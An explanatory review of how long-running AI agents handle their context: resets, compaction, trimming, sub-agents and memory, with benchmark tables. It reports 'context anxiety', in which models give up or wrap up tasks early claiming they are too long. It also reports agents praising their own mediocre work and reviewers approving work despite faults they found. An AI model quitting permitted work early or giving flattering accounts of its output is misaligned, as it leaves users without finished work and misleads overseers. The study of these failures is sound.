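In the test of the harness, GPT-5.4 worked through whole benchmarks in one session, without a reset between tasks. The comparison runs used a fresh session for each task.

| Tasks solved | One continuous session | Fresh session per task |
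|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 68.25% | 68.40% |
| SWE-bench Lite (50 tasks) | 43.00% | 40.00% |
| Recovery Bench | 66.80% | 69.75% |
| LongCLI Bench | 20.00% | 20.00% |

Semenov and Dorofeev present this as evidence that a session can continue indefinitely. Their experiment also compares trimming with a bare reset between tasks, and the two perform about equally well. The tasks were unrelated, so resetting discarded nothing useful. No run kept everything, so the experiment can't show how much the old material would have hurt performance.

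Lowering the limit to about 50,000 tokens caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent re-explored the same code. The only evidence on related tasks is a small case study with one run per method. In the Linux kernel work, an agent using the episode method still had the details of its first task during the second, while an agent using compaction needed extra tool calls to recover them. Across the case study, the episode method cost 23% less. However, the agent using it got stuck in a loop later in the kernel work and needed human help.

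The order of removal has a weakness that these tests don't cover. File contents that the agent read before an edit count as exploration, so they stay in the context after the record of the edit is removed. They are stale by Liu and colleagues' definition, and the history no longer contains the one entry that would show they are out of date. This hardly matters when tasks are unrelated, but it could mislead the agent in a long project on one set of files. The harness also gives the agent a current list of changed files at every turn, which may be enough of a warning.

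### Hiding or summarising old tool output in coding tasks

Coding agents are a good test of the two common ways to shorten a history because they produce a lot of tool output and can reread most of it. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared hiding old output, a form of trimming, with having a model summarise it, and concluded that hiding is as efficient. In a check on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the small model GPT-4.1-mini, hiding worked best when the ten most recent outputs stayed visible, and results were worse with 20. Asking the summarising model to add feedback on the agent's work raised the cost but didn't help the agent solve more tasks.

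Wang and colleagues include a similar comparison with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 40 tasks.

| Method | Code | All four domains | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 72.9 | 67.5 | 1.89M |
| Window of 5 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 2.95M |
| Window of 10 | 74.4 | 62.1 | 1.98M |
| Window of 20 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 2.02M |
| Summary every 3 steps | 65.4 | 60.5 | 2.21M |
| Summary every 5 steps | 83.6 | 70.2 | 2.37M |

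On code tasks, how aggressively a method cut the history mattered more than whether it trimmed or summarised. Both methods beat full history at their least aggressive setting and scored below it at their most aggressive. The window of five also used 56% more tokens than full history, presumably because the agent had to repeat work it could no longer see. The overall averages imply that there were only ten code tasks, so a single task can move a score by up to ten points, and the ranking of the better methods may be due to chance.

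The best window in these tests ranges from five or ten calls for the expense form to 20 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each snapshot of the expense form shows its whole current state, so a few recent calls contain nearly everything the agent needs. A coding task's state is spread over many files and test results, so an agent that keeps only the latest few calls has to retrieve the rest repeatedly.

### From selective removal to a complete reset

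Adding up the effects of partial removals can't predict the effect of a reset, because one part of a history often substitutes for another. In one of Wang and colleagues' office tasks, deleting all reasoning except the latest did not lower the score, and deleting only the latest lowered it from 0.87 to 0.76. Deleting all the reasoning lowered it to 0.67, a drop almost twice the sum of the other two. The exact size of this drop is uncertain, since the same deletion scored 0.81 in another set of runs. A complete reset also removes the tool results, which these deletions left in place. But the web-search experiments suggest that a reset can free an agent from a bad plan, which trimming a few old results may not do.

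*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a complete reset by comparing agents with and without a history on the same final task. Six models worked with small calendar, task-list and mail services. In two groups, the agent first completed one task successfully, and the service then either stayed the same or changed silently, for example by reversing a priority scale so that 4 became the highest value instead of 1. After a change, the service still accepted requests in the old form but stored the wrong result. A third group did the final task with no history, as if after a bare reset.

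When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents with valid experience always succeeded, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, and agents with outdated experience 23%. Clearing the history would therefore lower the success rate by 37 percentage points if the service had stayed the same and raise it by 40 if it had changed. By these figures, clearing it improves the average success rate only if the chance of a change exceeds 48%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks and agents with outdated experience in 26–49%, so the threshold would be below 25%.

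Experienced agents failed because they stopped checking the documentation. Even when it was complete, at most 6% of them searched it before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. Some copied the old field name even though the current tool description listed the new one. The share of agents that succeeded despite a change fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. These failures resulted from earlier success, unlike those in self-conditioning.

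Xu and colleagues also tested tasks that depended on the history, such as inviting "my review panel" after the user had named its members in the earlier request. Without the history, agents succeeded 3–10% of the time. Notes preserved the names and reduced the harm from outdated habits. A silent change lowered success by 53 points when the old conversation stayed in context, but by 20 to 30 points when a new session received a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script instead. Some harm remained because 60–73% of the memory files contained the old field or value.

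Checking the result worked about as well as forgetting, and it didn't discard useful history. Agents with outdated experience were told to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch. They succeeded 69% of the time with incomplete documentation, slightly more often than agents with no history, and 91% of the time with complete documentation. However, they needed more than twice as many model calls as agents whose experience was still valid. The method also requires a service whose stored data the agent can read.

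## What developers report from long-running agents

In 2025, Anthropic added resets to the harness it used for long coding jobs. It later removed the resets because a newer model no longer had the problem they addressed. Accounts like this cover longer and more realistic work than most experiments. But they rarely compare two versions of a harness that differ in only one way, and many come from companies that sell the models.

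### Why Anthropic added resets

Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up their work too early as they neared their estimate of where the context window ended. Developers call this context anxiety. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin.

Sonnet 4.5 can track how many tokens remain in its context window. In its prompting guide, Anthropic suggested telling the model that the harness would compact the context automatically, so it shouldn't stop early to save tokens. Anthropic also advised developers to consider starting a new context window instead of compacting, because Sonnet 4.5 was very good at working out the state of a project from its files.

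Compaction alone wasn't enough for Anthropic's own long-running agent, and the company describes resets with handoff as essential to the design. It published the agent's harness in November 2025. According to a summary on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, Anthropic designed the harness in response to agents that forgot their progress, repeated work, misjudged whether they had finished, or left a project half broken.

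A first agent, the initializer, turned a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a set of files. According to AI Engineer's summary of a conference talk, these were a feature list, a progress file, a setup script, a Git repository (which records every version of the code) and flags showing which features passed their tests. Each later session started with no memory of the earlier ones, made some progress and, as VentureBeat reported, left files for the next session.

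Anthropic says the resets solved the core problem, but it gives no figures for the improvement or for the added complexity, tokens and delay.

### Why a summary did not have the same effect

Anthropic attributes the success of resets where compaction failed to the clean start they give the agent, since the anxiety can persist without one. Length can't explain the difference, because the two methods can leave contexts of almost the same size, as they did in He's species comparison.

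A summary may still describe a long session that is nearly over, while a new instance starts with an empty context window and a list of unfinished features. The summary could also repeat the agent's plans to wrap up, and the model would then tend to follow them. Anthropic hasn't published a test of these explanations. A test could give a model the same summary either as the continuation of its session or as a handoff from another agent.

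Guidance for a later model suggests that signs of a context limit matter more than the amount of text. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes rare cases in which the model suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand off, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises hiding the countdown or, failing that, telling the model that it has ample context left.

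### A laboratory test of context anxiety

Igbinedion and colleagues tested six models for the behaviour with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 4,095 for twelve. The researchers chose puzzles whose solutions fit within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then searched the reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete. The table shows how many of each model's failures involved giving up with such a statement.

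| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 is near the bottom, although it was the model for which Anthropic needed resets, possibly because the puzzle calls for a single response, while Anthropic's agents were hours into a session. The panel also counted only explicit statements, so it would have missed a model that cut its work short without saying so. The puzzle and the coding agents may therefore show two different behaviours that have been given the same name.

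To estimate the harm, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted the equation

Y = α + βC + μ_m + γ_d + ε,

where Y is accuracy, C is the strength of the anxiety that the panel detected, μ_m adjusts for the model and γ_d for the number of disks. The estimate of β was −0.153, meaning that accuracy was about 15 points lower when a response showed anxiety. Correct answers were also 54% longer. But the equation assumes that each increase in the number of disks lowers every model's accuracy equally. In reality, models reach their limits at different sizes, and a model is likely both to give up and to fail beyond its own limit. Part of the 15 points may therefore reflect ordinary difficulty.

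The researchers also asked each model, after it had finished, how many tokens its solution had required. Models overestimated by about 24% when their reasoning showed anxiety and underestimated by 19% when it didn't. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work makes models give up. However, the models gave these estimates afterward, so a difficult attempt could have produced both the high estimate and the anxious statements.

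Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions that showed no anxiety reduced the behaviour. The training puzzles had an even number of disks, and the test puzzles had an odd number. The rate of detected anxiety fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven. Accuracy with five disks rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, which is only two more puzzles out of 30. Accuracy fell to 46.7% for a version trained on all correct solutions, including anxious ones.

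### How the resets became unnecessary

Anthropic then ran the harness on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the model no longer wrapped up prematurely and that the resets "had become dead weight", a phrase also used in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). The company's more detailed account, from March 2026, is slightly more cautious, reporting that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. The new version of the harness ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

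None of these posts reports success rates with and without resets on the same tasks. The March account does compare a full harness with a single agent, both using Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a playable game, while the central feature of the single agent's version didn't work. But this harness no longer used resets. Unlike the single agent, it had a planner, a reviewer and work divided into stages, so the comparison doesn't show whether clearing the context helps.

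It is hard to defend any general claim for or against resets, because the same reset was essential with one model and only added overhead with the next. Training can evidently remove the weakness that a reset works around, and developers can't know in advance which weaknesses the next model will have. Anthropic replaced resets with compaction, so the case doesn't show that Opus 4.5 works best with its full history. Newer Claude models also use compaction far better than Sonnet 4.5 did.

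"Dead weight" suggests that the resets wasted effort more than they did harm. Anthropic also says outdated parts of a harness can hold back a model's performance, but it doesn't report that Opus 4.5 completed fewer tasks with resets than without them. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still advised developers using its latest models to consider starting a new context window instead of using compaction, because these models are very good at recovering the state of a project from files.

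### Advice for the newest Claude models

Anthropic's advice for its 2026 models mostly favours long sessions. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 can keep working productively for days. Cognition, which coined the term "context anxiety", now trusts this model to work through the night, according to Anthropic's promotional customer story *Working at the frontier*.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends an instruction for unattended work that includes the line "Do not stop because the context or session is long." But in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic still warns that performance degrades as the context window fills, and it bases most of its advice there on this constraint.

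Clearing context early saves less money than it used to. With Fable 5.1, text that a harness resends unchanged costs 2.5% of the normal input price. Resending the 335,279 tokens at the end of He's run would cost about as much as sending 8,400 new ones. Anthropic therefore warns that compacting early to save money may sacrifice too much intelligence, and suggests that developers try compacting later.

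According to the same guide, replacing the whole history is simpler than editing parts of it, because Anthropic's platform accepts the model's stored reasoning only if everything before it is unchanged. If a developer's own harness rewrites an old tool result, the platform may reject the request or drop the reasoning that followed. Replacing the whole history with a summary avoids this problem because no old reasoning remains to check. Developers can also let the platform trim the history.

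### Using a new instance as a reviewer

Anthropic dropped resets for the agent doing the work but kept a separate agent to review it. Agents asked to judge their own output tended to praise it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. Using a separate reviewer didn't remove this leniency, but Anthropic found it far easier to make that reviewer sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. Early versions of the reviewer found real faults but then gave reasons to approve the work anyway, so Anthropic's engineer had to read the logs and revise the reviewer's instructions several times.

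How much the reviewer helped depended on the task and the model. With Opus 4.5, the reviewer caught significant faults throughout a build. With Opus 4.6, it was unnecessary for work the model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder parts. In one run, the reviewer noticed that a music program's record button did nothing except switch on and off. This reviewer had its own grading criteria and could click through the finished program in a browser, so its success can't be attributed to a fresh context alone.

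*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews done in the same session with reviews done in a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works (computer programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions, with three runs of each. In the table, precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors the reviewer found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, calculated for each work and then averaged.

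| Type of review | What the reviewer read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

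A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single same-session review (p = 0.26). Song had originally reported an advantage over both, but later found that 92% of the descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. That run had an unusually low score, and without it the advantage over a single review was no longer significant.

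The remaining result is harder to interpret because the review language also changed. The works were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the old session but in English in the new one. Using English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the scores, because the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions. The test may also understate the value of a fresh reviewer, since the errors were planted and the model had no earlier reasoning of its own to defend.

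*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another of Song's experiments, in which a second round of review raised false positives by 62% and lowered performance overall. Who appears to have written the text may also affect a review. Song cites a test by Tsui in which 14 open models without reasoning often failed to correct errors in their own output, although they corrected identical errors in text from outside. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%. If newer models have the same blind spot, a reviewer could correct more errors simply because the work is presented as someone else's.

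Anthropic recommends reviewers with a fresh context for Fable 5, saying these "tend to outperform self-critique", but gives no figures. The main agent keeps its history when such a reviewer is added, so evidence that these reviewers help can't show that the main agent should also start fresh.

### Giving sub-agents their own context

A main agent can assign part of a task to a sub-agent, another instance that works in its own context and returns a result. The sub-agent's searches and the files it reads never enter the main agent's history. Anthropic reports that letting Opus 4.6 create sub-agents improved its results on BrowseComp by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The company doesn't give the number of tokens used, so some of this small gain may come from extra searching.

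Filtering text before it entered the context had a much larger effect. When Opus 4.6 could write code to select the useful parts of its tool results, its BrowseComp accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. This resembles trimming, except that the unwanted text never reaches the model and the agent chooses what to keep based on the question.

Using more fresh contexts isn't always better. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6 sometimes created sub-agents to explore code when a simple text search would have been faster. For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends sub-agents that keep their context from one subtask to the next, which saves time and money because the provider can reuse stored computation.

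### Restarting an agent in a loop

Some developers keep an agent working by starting it again whenever it stops, a technique known as the Ralph Wiggum method, after a character in *The Simpsons*. In the version that clears the context, a script launches a new instance with the same instructions each time. The instance reads a task list and progress notes, completes some work, updates the files and stops. Each restart in this version is a reset with handoff. Anthropic also mentions versions that use hooks, which are commands that run at set points in a session. A hook can send the agent back to work without clearing its context.

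Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can use this method to build a working long-running agent in an evening, with only a command-line script and one structured text file. Osmani considers most of what Google and Anthropic sell to be the same method with better recovery, security and monitoring.

The evidence for these loops comes mainly from engineers' experience. Nouri (2026) reports in *The rise and fall of Fable* that relatively hands-off looping gives some of the best results on isolated problems that a developer can define in advance or that have very clear criteria for success, such as web apps or faster code for graphics chips. For larger software projects, Nouri expects careful human planning and review to remain important for some time. A clear criterion is particularly useful after a reset, because the new instance can run a test instead of relying on the previous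 instance's notes. Anthropic's guide for Sonnet 4.5 recommended that each new session run a basic test of the whole program before adding features.

*AgentDiscover* offers some experimental support, since resets helped its agent when recent proposals had brought no improvement. But its harness reset the agent because progress had stalled, while a simple loop restarts the agent whenever it stops. A fair test of a loop would also have to compare it with an agent allowed the same amount of work without resets.

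Restarting an agent won't correct a mistake that comes from the model's training. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a Pokémon game, spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. In the 1996 game the guard wants lemonade, and only the 2004 remake requires tea. Breunig classes this as context poisoning, in which a false statement enters the context and the model keeps relying on it. If the model learned about the tea in training, though, a new instance could make the same mistake, and a reset that kept no notes would delete the record of the failed search.

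### Letting the model decide what to clear

In all the harnesses above except those with sub-agents, the developer's software controls when the context is cleared. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models do better when they control this themselves. In NVIDIA's NOOA harness, a model could replace any stretch of its history with a summary and later retrieve the original text from an archive. The harness showed the model how full its context was, warned it near the limit and instructed it to consider compaction only at 85% of the budget. In the comparison runs, the harness compacted the history automatically at 80%, keeping the initial instructions and the ten latest events.

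The researchers tested the models on 90 questions about US government finances, which required searching a large collection of documents, and on 22 machine-learning competitions. They set context budgets between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens, using the small budgets to imitate much longer tasks. The table shows how the models edited their histories, across all budgets.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
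|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one edit | 42–53% | 42–53% | 42–53% | 4% |
| Median reduction in context per edit | 3.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Edits after which the model retrieved removed text | 18.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% | 14.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol gained most from managing its own context. On the document questions with a budget of 32,000 tokens, it scored 56%, compared with 21% under automatic compaction. At the same budget, Kimi K3 scored almost the same either way, 43% and 41%, but it read 41% fewer tokens when it chose its own edits. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less, and Opus 5.5 did worse than with automatic compaction until the budget was large. The advantage of self-management shrank as budgets grew. In the machine-learning competitions, it was small and appeared only at the tightest budgets.

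Part of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain may come from a weak comparison. Ten recent events can include several long documents, which leave little room in a 32,000-token budget. The harness also deleted the oldest events, whatever they contained, when a request exceeded the budget.

Most of the models compacted much earlier without the instruction to wait. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 made its first edit when the context was 29% full, compared with about 84% with the instruction. Opus 5.5, which had almost never edited its history with the instruction, did so regularly without it, starting when the context was 16% full. Devoto and colleagues call this early compaction context anxiety too, although the agent shortens its history instead of ending its work. They suggest that penalising long outputs during training may encourage it.

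Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower when they cleared their context with plenty of room left. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more and no instruction about when to clear, they scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change. Eight points is about seven questions out of 90, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Opus 5.5's response to the warning resembles the early wrapping up that first led Anthropic to use resets. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, it usually acknowledged the warning and gave its answer, while the other models mostly compacted their history and continued. Opus 5.5 had some reason to finish early, because the limit here was real and a run that repeatedly exceeded it counted as a failure. But it could also have compacted its history and continued. Opus 4.5 may have stopped wrapping up early in Anthropic's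 harness, but later Claude models may still do so in other settings.

The archive makes mistakes in clearing less harmful because the agent can retrieve removed text, as GPT-6.1 Sol did after almost a fifth of its edits. Anthropic's hosted agents have a similar safeguard. Nobody can reliably predict which parts of a history an agent will need, so Anthropic keeps a complete log outside the context, and the harness can fetch any earlier part of it. The agent can then recover details that its handoff notes left out, if it recognises that something is missing.

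## Tasks in which keeping information raises performance

An archive is worth keeping only when a task's later steps need details from earlier ones. On these tasks, agents can perform much worse if the harness keeps only their recent steps, as image-search agents did after bare resets. But the best-performing agents usually don't keep the whole transcript in context.

### Late steps that need early details

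*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to pay $20 to each of seven coworkers. The agent finds their account records at step 9, then refills its balance, and needs the records again at step 33. A harness that kept only the last five steps would have deleted the records by then.

The study compared several ways of handling the agent's history, using Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The tests were 168 tasks in AppWorld (a simulation of everyday apps), 95 office tasks and 40 customer-support conversations for a telecom company. The table shows results averaged across the three models.

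| Tasks completed | Full history | Last five steps | Latest step and four retrieved ones | CarryOn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 54.2% | 48.4% | 28.2% | 78.8% |
| Office tasks | 60.4% | 55.4% | 45.3% | 67.4% |
| Telecom support | 72.5% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 80.8% |

Keeping only the last five steps lowered success in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, but by only 3.3 points on average. Keeping the latest step and four older ones chosen by a standard retrieval model lowered it by 21 points, so keeping poorly chosen steps can hurt performance more than keeping only the most recent ones.

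CarryOn gives the model a progress note of at most 128 tokens, along with pieces of old tool results chosen by a trained selector. The note lists finished work, remaining work and the next operation. On AppWorld, removing the note lowered Claude's success rate from 79.8% to 66.1%. Replacing the selector's choices with the most recent results lowered it by only 3.6 points, or six tasks. The note therefore mattered more than the choice of old results, although 31–49% of the pieces the selector chose were at least ten steps old. The selector was trained on successful runs of the same kinds of tasks, and each setting was run only once.

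Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026), in *Pack Light, CarryOn*, found a larger loss with an unrelated system of the same name. They compared five methods on 40 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop-computer tasks such as editing a presentation or completing a lab report. Every method used Claude Opus 4.7 and had a limit of 500 steps per task. The partial score gives credit for the finished parts of a task.

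| Method | Text kept after clearing | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | – | 9 | 50.3% |
| Recent messages only | 12,100 characters | 6 | 37.4% |
| Ordinary summary | 17,600 | 6 | 44.9% |
| Summary organised around results | 23,900 | 8 | 50.9% |
| CarryOn | 21,500 | 9 | 55.9% |

Keeping only recent messages lowered the partial score by 12.9 points, and using an ordinary summary lowered it by 5.4. Lu and colleagues conclude that compressing the history isn't enough to let an agent continue a task. The guided summary recovered the loss by recording usable results, where to find them and the conditions under which they remain valid, along with open goals and constraints. CarryOn stores these as separate records and updates only the ones that new work affects, instead of rewriting the whole summary. On the full benchmark, it raised the partial score from 43.9%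 to 49.7% and cut the tokens per task from 40.1 million to 19.3 million.

A computer-use agent's documents preserve much of its work, but a half-finished lab report doesn't show which calculations the agent still has to resolve. When the researchers hid CarryOn's record of goals and constraints from the agent, its partial-credit score fell from 55.9% to 44.0%. Hiding the record of results lowered the score to 44.6% and raised the number of model calls by 24%, because the agent had to recover or redo earlier work. The number of fully completed tasks barely changed (seven without the first record and ten without the second, compared with nine with both), so the evidence for both losses comes from partial credit.

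### Compaction scores and memory folders

Anthropic reports that its models have become better at choosing what to remember. With compaction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. These scores are consistent with the company's decision to replace resets with compaction once Opus 4.5 was available. Anthropic's published set-up for Opus 4.6 compacts the context at 50,000 tokens and limits the total tokens a model can use before it must answer. Raising that limit from one million to ten million improved the scores of both Opus models, but Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43%.

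The series uses the same questions and set-up for each model. Better summaries may partly explain the rising scores, but the newer models are also better at searching. Sonnet 4.5's flat score could reflect poor summaries or its tendency to finish early, which would leave a larger budget unused. Anthropic reports no runs with a bare reset, so the series can't show how much the summaries helped. In DeepSeek's test on the same benchmark, a bare reset beat compaction.

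The evidence for memory folders is more direct, because the model stays the same. A memory folder is a set of files that the agent can write to during a task and read later. In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports these scores on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | Old tool results cleared | Old tool results cleared, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.6% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.4% | 67.2% |
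| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 54.7% |

On the benchmark's 830 questions, Sonnet 4.5 answered 57 more correctly with the folder, and Haiku 4.5 answered 18 more. Each score comes from a single run, and Haiku's gain could easily be due to chance. Both columns use trimming, so the agent without a folder still kept much more than it would have after a bare reset. The agent with the folder may also have had a larger token budget. In related tests, Anthropic combined the folder with a tool for starting a new context and allowed up to a million tokens across resets. If it did the same here, extra searching would account for part of the gain.

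A folder can only help if the model writes down something useful. Anthropic compared two models after 14,000 steps of playing Pokémon. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town. It had written 31 files, mostly recording what game characters had said, and two were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten files sorted into directories. One file listed lessons from its own failures, such as defeating a certain opponent before it could put the player's Pokémon to sleep. It also recorded that a wall on one floor was solid along a stretch of 20 squares, so a later instance would not have to test each square again.

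The comparison suggests that a reset with handoff would have hurt the older model much more, because a new instance would have received notes about caterpillars. It doesn't show that better notes caused the faster progress, since Opus 4.6 is a stronger model overall and had more successes to write about.

### Related tasks with memory on and off

*Magnolia* (2026), which describes an agent for computational chemistry, replayed project tasks with the agent's memory on, with it off, and, as a control, with the decisive facts pasted into the prompt. One task was to configure a docking program, which predicts how a molecule binds to a protein. All four runs with memory passed ten out of ten checks, while the two runs without it passed one and four. In every task, the agent given the facts passed the checks on which the runs with and without memory differed. The agent without memory could therefore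 do the chemistry but lacked knowledge specific to the project.

An agent also needs to keep facts about its user, because it can't work them out from the task. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent on 12 such facts. When the agent periodically rewrote its text memory, it acted on 64% of them in tasks similar to earlier ones and 53% in different tasks. Without the rewrite, it acted on 8% in both. Results varied widely between the three histories tested, but not enough to explain the gap. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested a second model that advises an agent during customer-service work. Without its store of facts and observations, the second model gave less reliable advice, and in airline tasks the agent did worse with that advice than with none.

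Keeping information helps less in coding, probably because the code itself contains much of what an agent needs. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks from real software repositories, after the agent had worked through earlier tasks from the same repository. It used 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three trial runs without memory. In three new runs without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of them and took an average of 185 steps. The table shows what changed when the agent received either the raw transcripts of its earlier work or notes from a memory system called A-Mem.

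| | Related earlier tasks | Related and unrelated tasks | Longer repository history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with transcripts, in points | +3.8 | +2.0 | +4.3 |
| Success with A-Mem, in points | +5.1 | +2.8 | +6.3 |
| Steps with transcripts | 142 | 115 | 113 |
| Steps with A-Mem | 178 | 181 | 184 |

These small net gains are the difference between larger gains and losses. When A-Mem was used with related history, 11.4% of outcomes changed from failure to success and 6.3% from success to failure. Some of these changes are due to chance, since an agent doesn't solve the same tasks in every run. But Chen and colleagues found that most of the failures caused by memory happened because agents reused old information without checking whether it applied.

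The transcripts cut the number of steps by up to 39%, apparently because they preserved details of how the agent had worked, which the notes tended to omit. But with the longest history, the agent read 32.9 million input tokens per task with transcripts and 6.5 million with A-Mem. The notes also led to slightly higher success rates in all three settings, though the differences could be due to chance.

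### When the stored information is wrong

Stored information can also make an agent fail a task it would otherwise solve. *STRATA* (2026) describes a case in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science tasks. In one family of tasks, the agent must find a living thing. An agent without memory solved these tasks, while Hermes, an agent with memory, scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. Hermes had retrieved a detailed procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, and followed it exactly. Adding links to warn the agent of such opposites raised the overall ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 89.8 when people placed the links by hand, and to 96.7 when a rule placed them.

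A note that was correct for one task can also be wrong for the next. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed Claude Opus 5 through a puzzle game in which one control reverses direction between some levels. In all three runs, the agent reused the direction from level 4 at level 5, where it was wrong. In two runs, it then changed its scripts to require the direction as an input each time, and at level 6 it tried both options and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it corrected the stored direction, reused it at level 6, and was wrong again. A note that reminds the agent to test the direction is safer than one that states it.

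Deleting a faulty lesson from an agent's memory may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which an agent writes a faulty lesson, follows it in a later task, and then draws a new lesson from that run that repeats the mistake. The paper's remedy is to store a record of each run and its outcome, and to write fresh guidance from these records for each new task. Across several benchmarks and models, this gave higher overall success on new tasks than the other memory designs tested and used the fewest model calls on average. Mistakes can still return through the stored runs, but the agent can't directly reuse a faulty lesson because no lessons are kept in memory.

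### Keeping information without keeping the transcript

An agent can have access to its whole history without reading all of it at every step. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on 701 tasks, each with linked subtasks in separate sessions. For example, an agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in another. All the methods below used the same small GPT-5 model.

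| Tasks solved | All tasks (average) | Web search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 16% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Five systems that rewrite history into memories | 12–14% | 10–24% | 11–19% | 25–45% |
| Keyword search over the original text | 17% | 28% | 18% | 40% |
| Search by meaning over the original text | 20% | 23% | 25% | 50% |

In web search, where a single subtask could produce more than 120,000 tokens, keeping the full transcript worked worse than every system that rewrote the history. In mathematics and physics, it worked better than all five of those systems, although He and colleagues write that external memory consistently helped there. Searching the original text by meaning matched or beat the full transcript in all three areas. With only 40 mathematics and 20 physics tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance. The test also had no condition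 without memory, so we can't tell how much a bare reset would have hurt performance.

*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines a short summary with retrieval during a single task. At each step, the model reads a compact state that lists constraints, facts, hypotheses and pieces of work marked open, blocked or completed. It writes only the changes to this state, along with its next action. An ordinary program stores every action and result in an archive and links each fact to the records that support it.

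The links matter when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. Suppose the agent inspects a configuration at step 6, decides it causes a bug, applies a fix and marks the work as completed. The inspection then drops out of the context. If a test fails at step 24, the program restores the original record so the agent can reconsider its diagnosis from the evidence. A plain summary would have kept only the diagnosis.

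To measure the separate value of this old evidence, Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek three times on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 80.0% of the tasks when it had records only for facts and work still in use, and 86.9% when it could also recover records from completed work, with almost the same number of tokens. The improvement was statistically significant in all three runs. The old records that the program brought back were 18 steps old on average.

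The agent used 209,000 tokens per task, which is 88% fewer than full history and 43.3% fewer than PACT, the strongest competing method, which keeps a compact record of actions and states. The agent also solved more tasks than PACT, but the difference was not significant in the run that the researchers tested. The next table also includes ACON, which summarises the history using guidelines refined from earlier failures. All rows except the first come from single runs.

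| Tasks solved | Full history | PACT | ACON | Semantic Context Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
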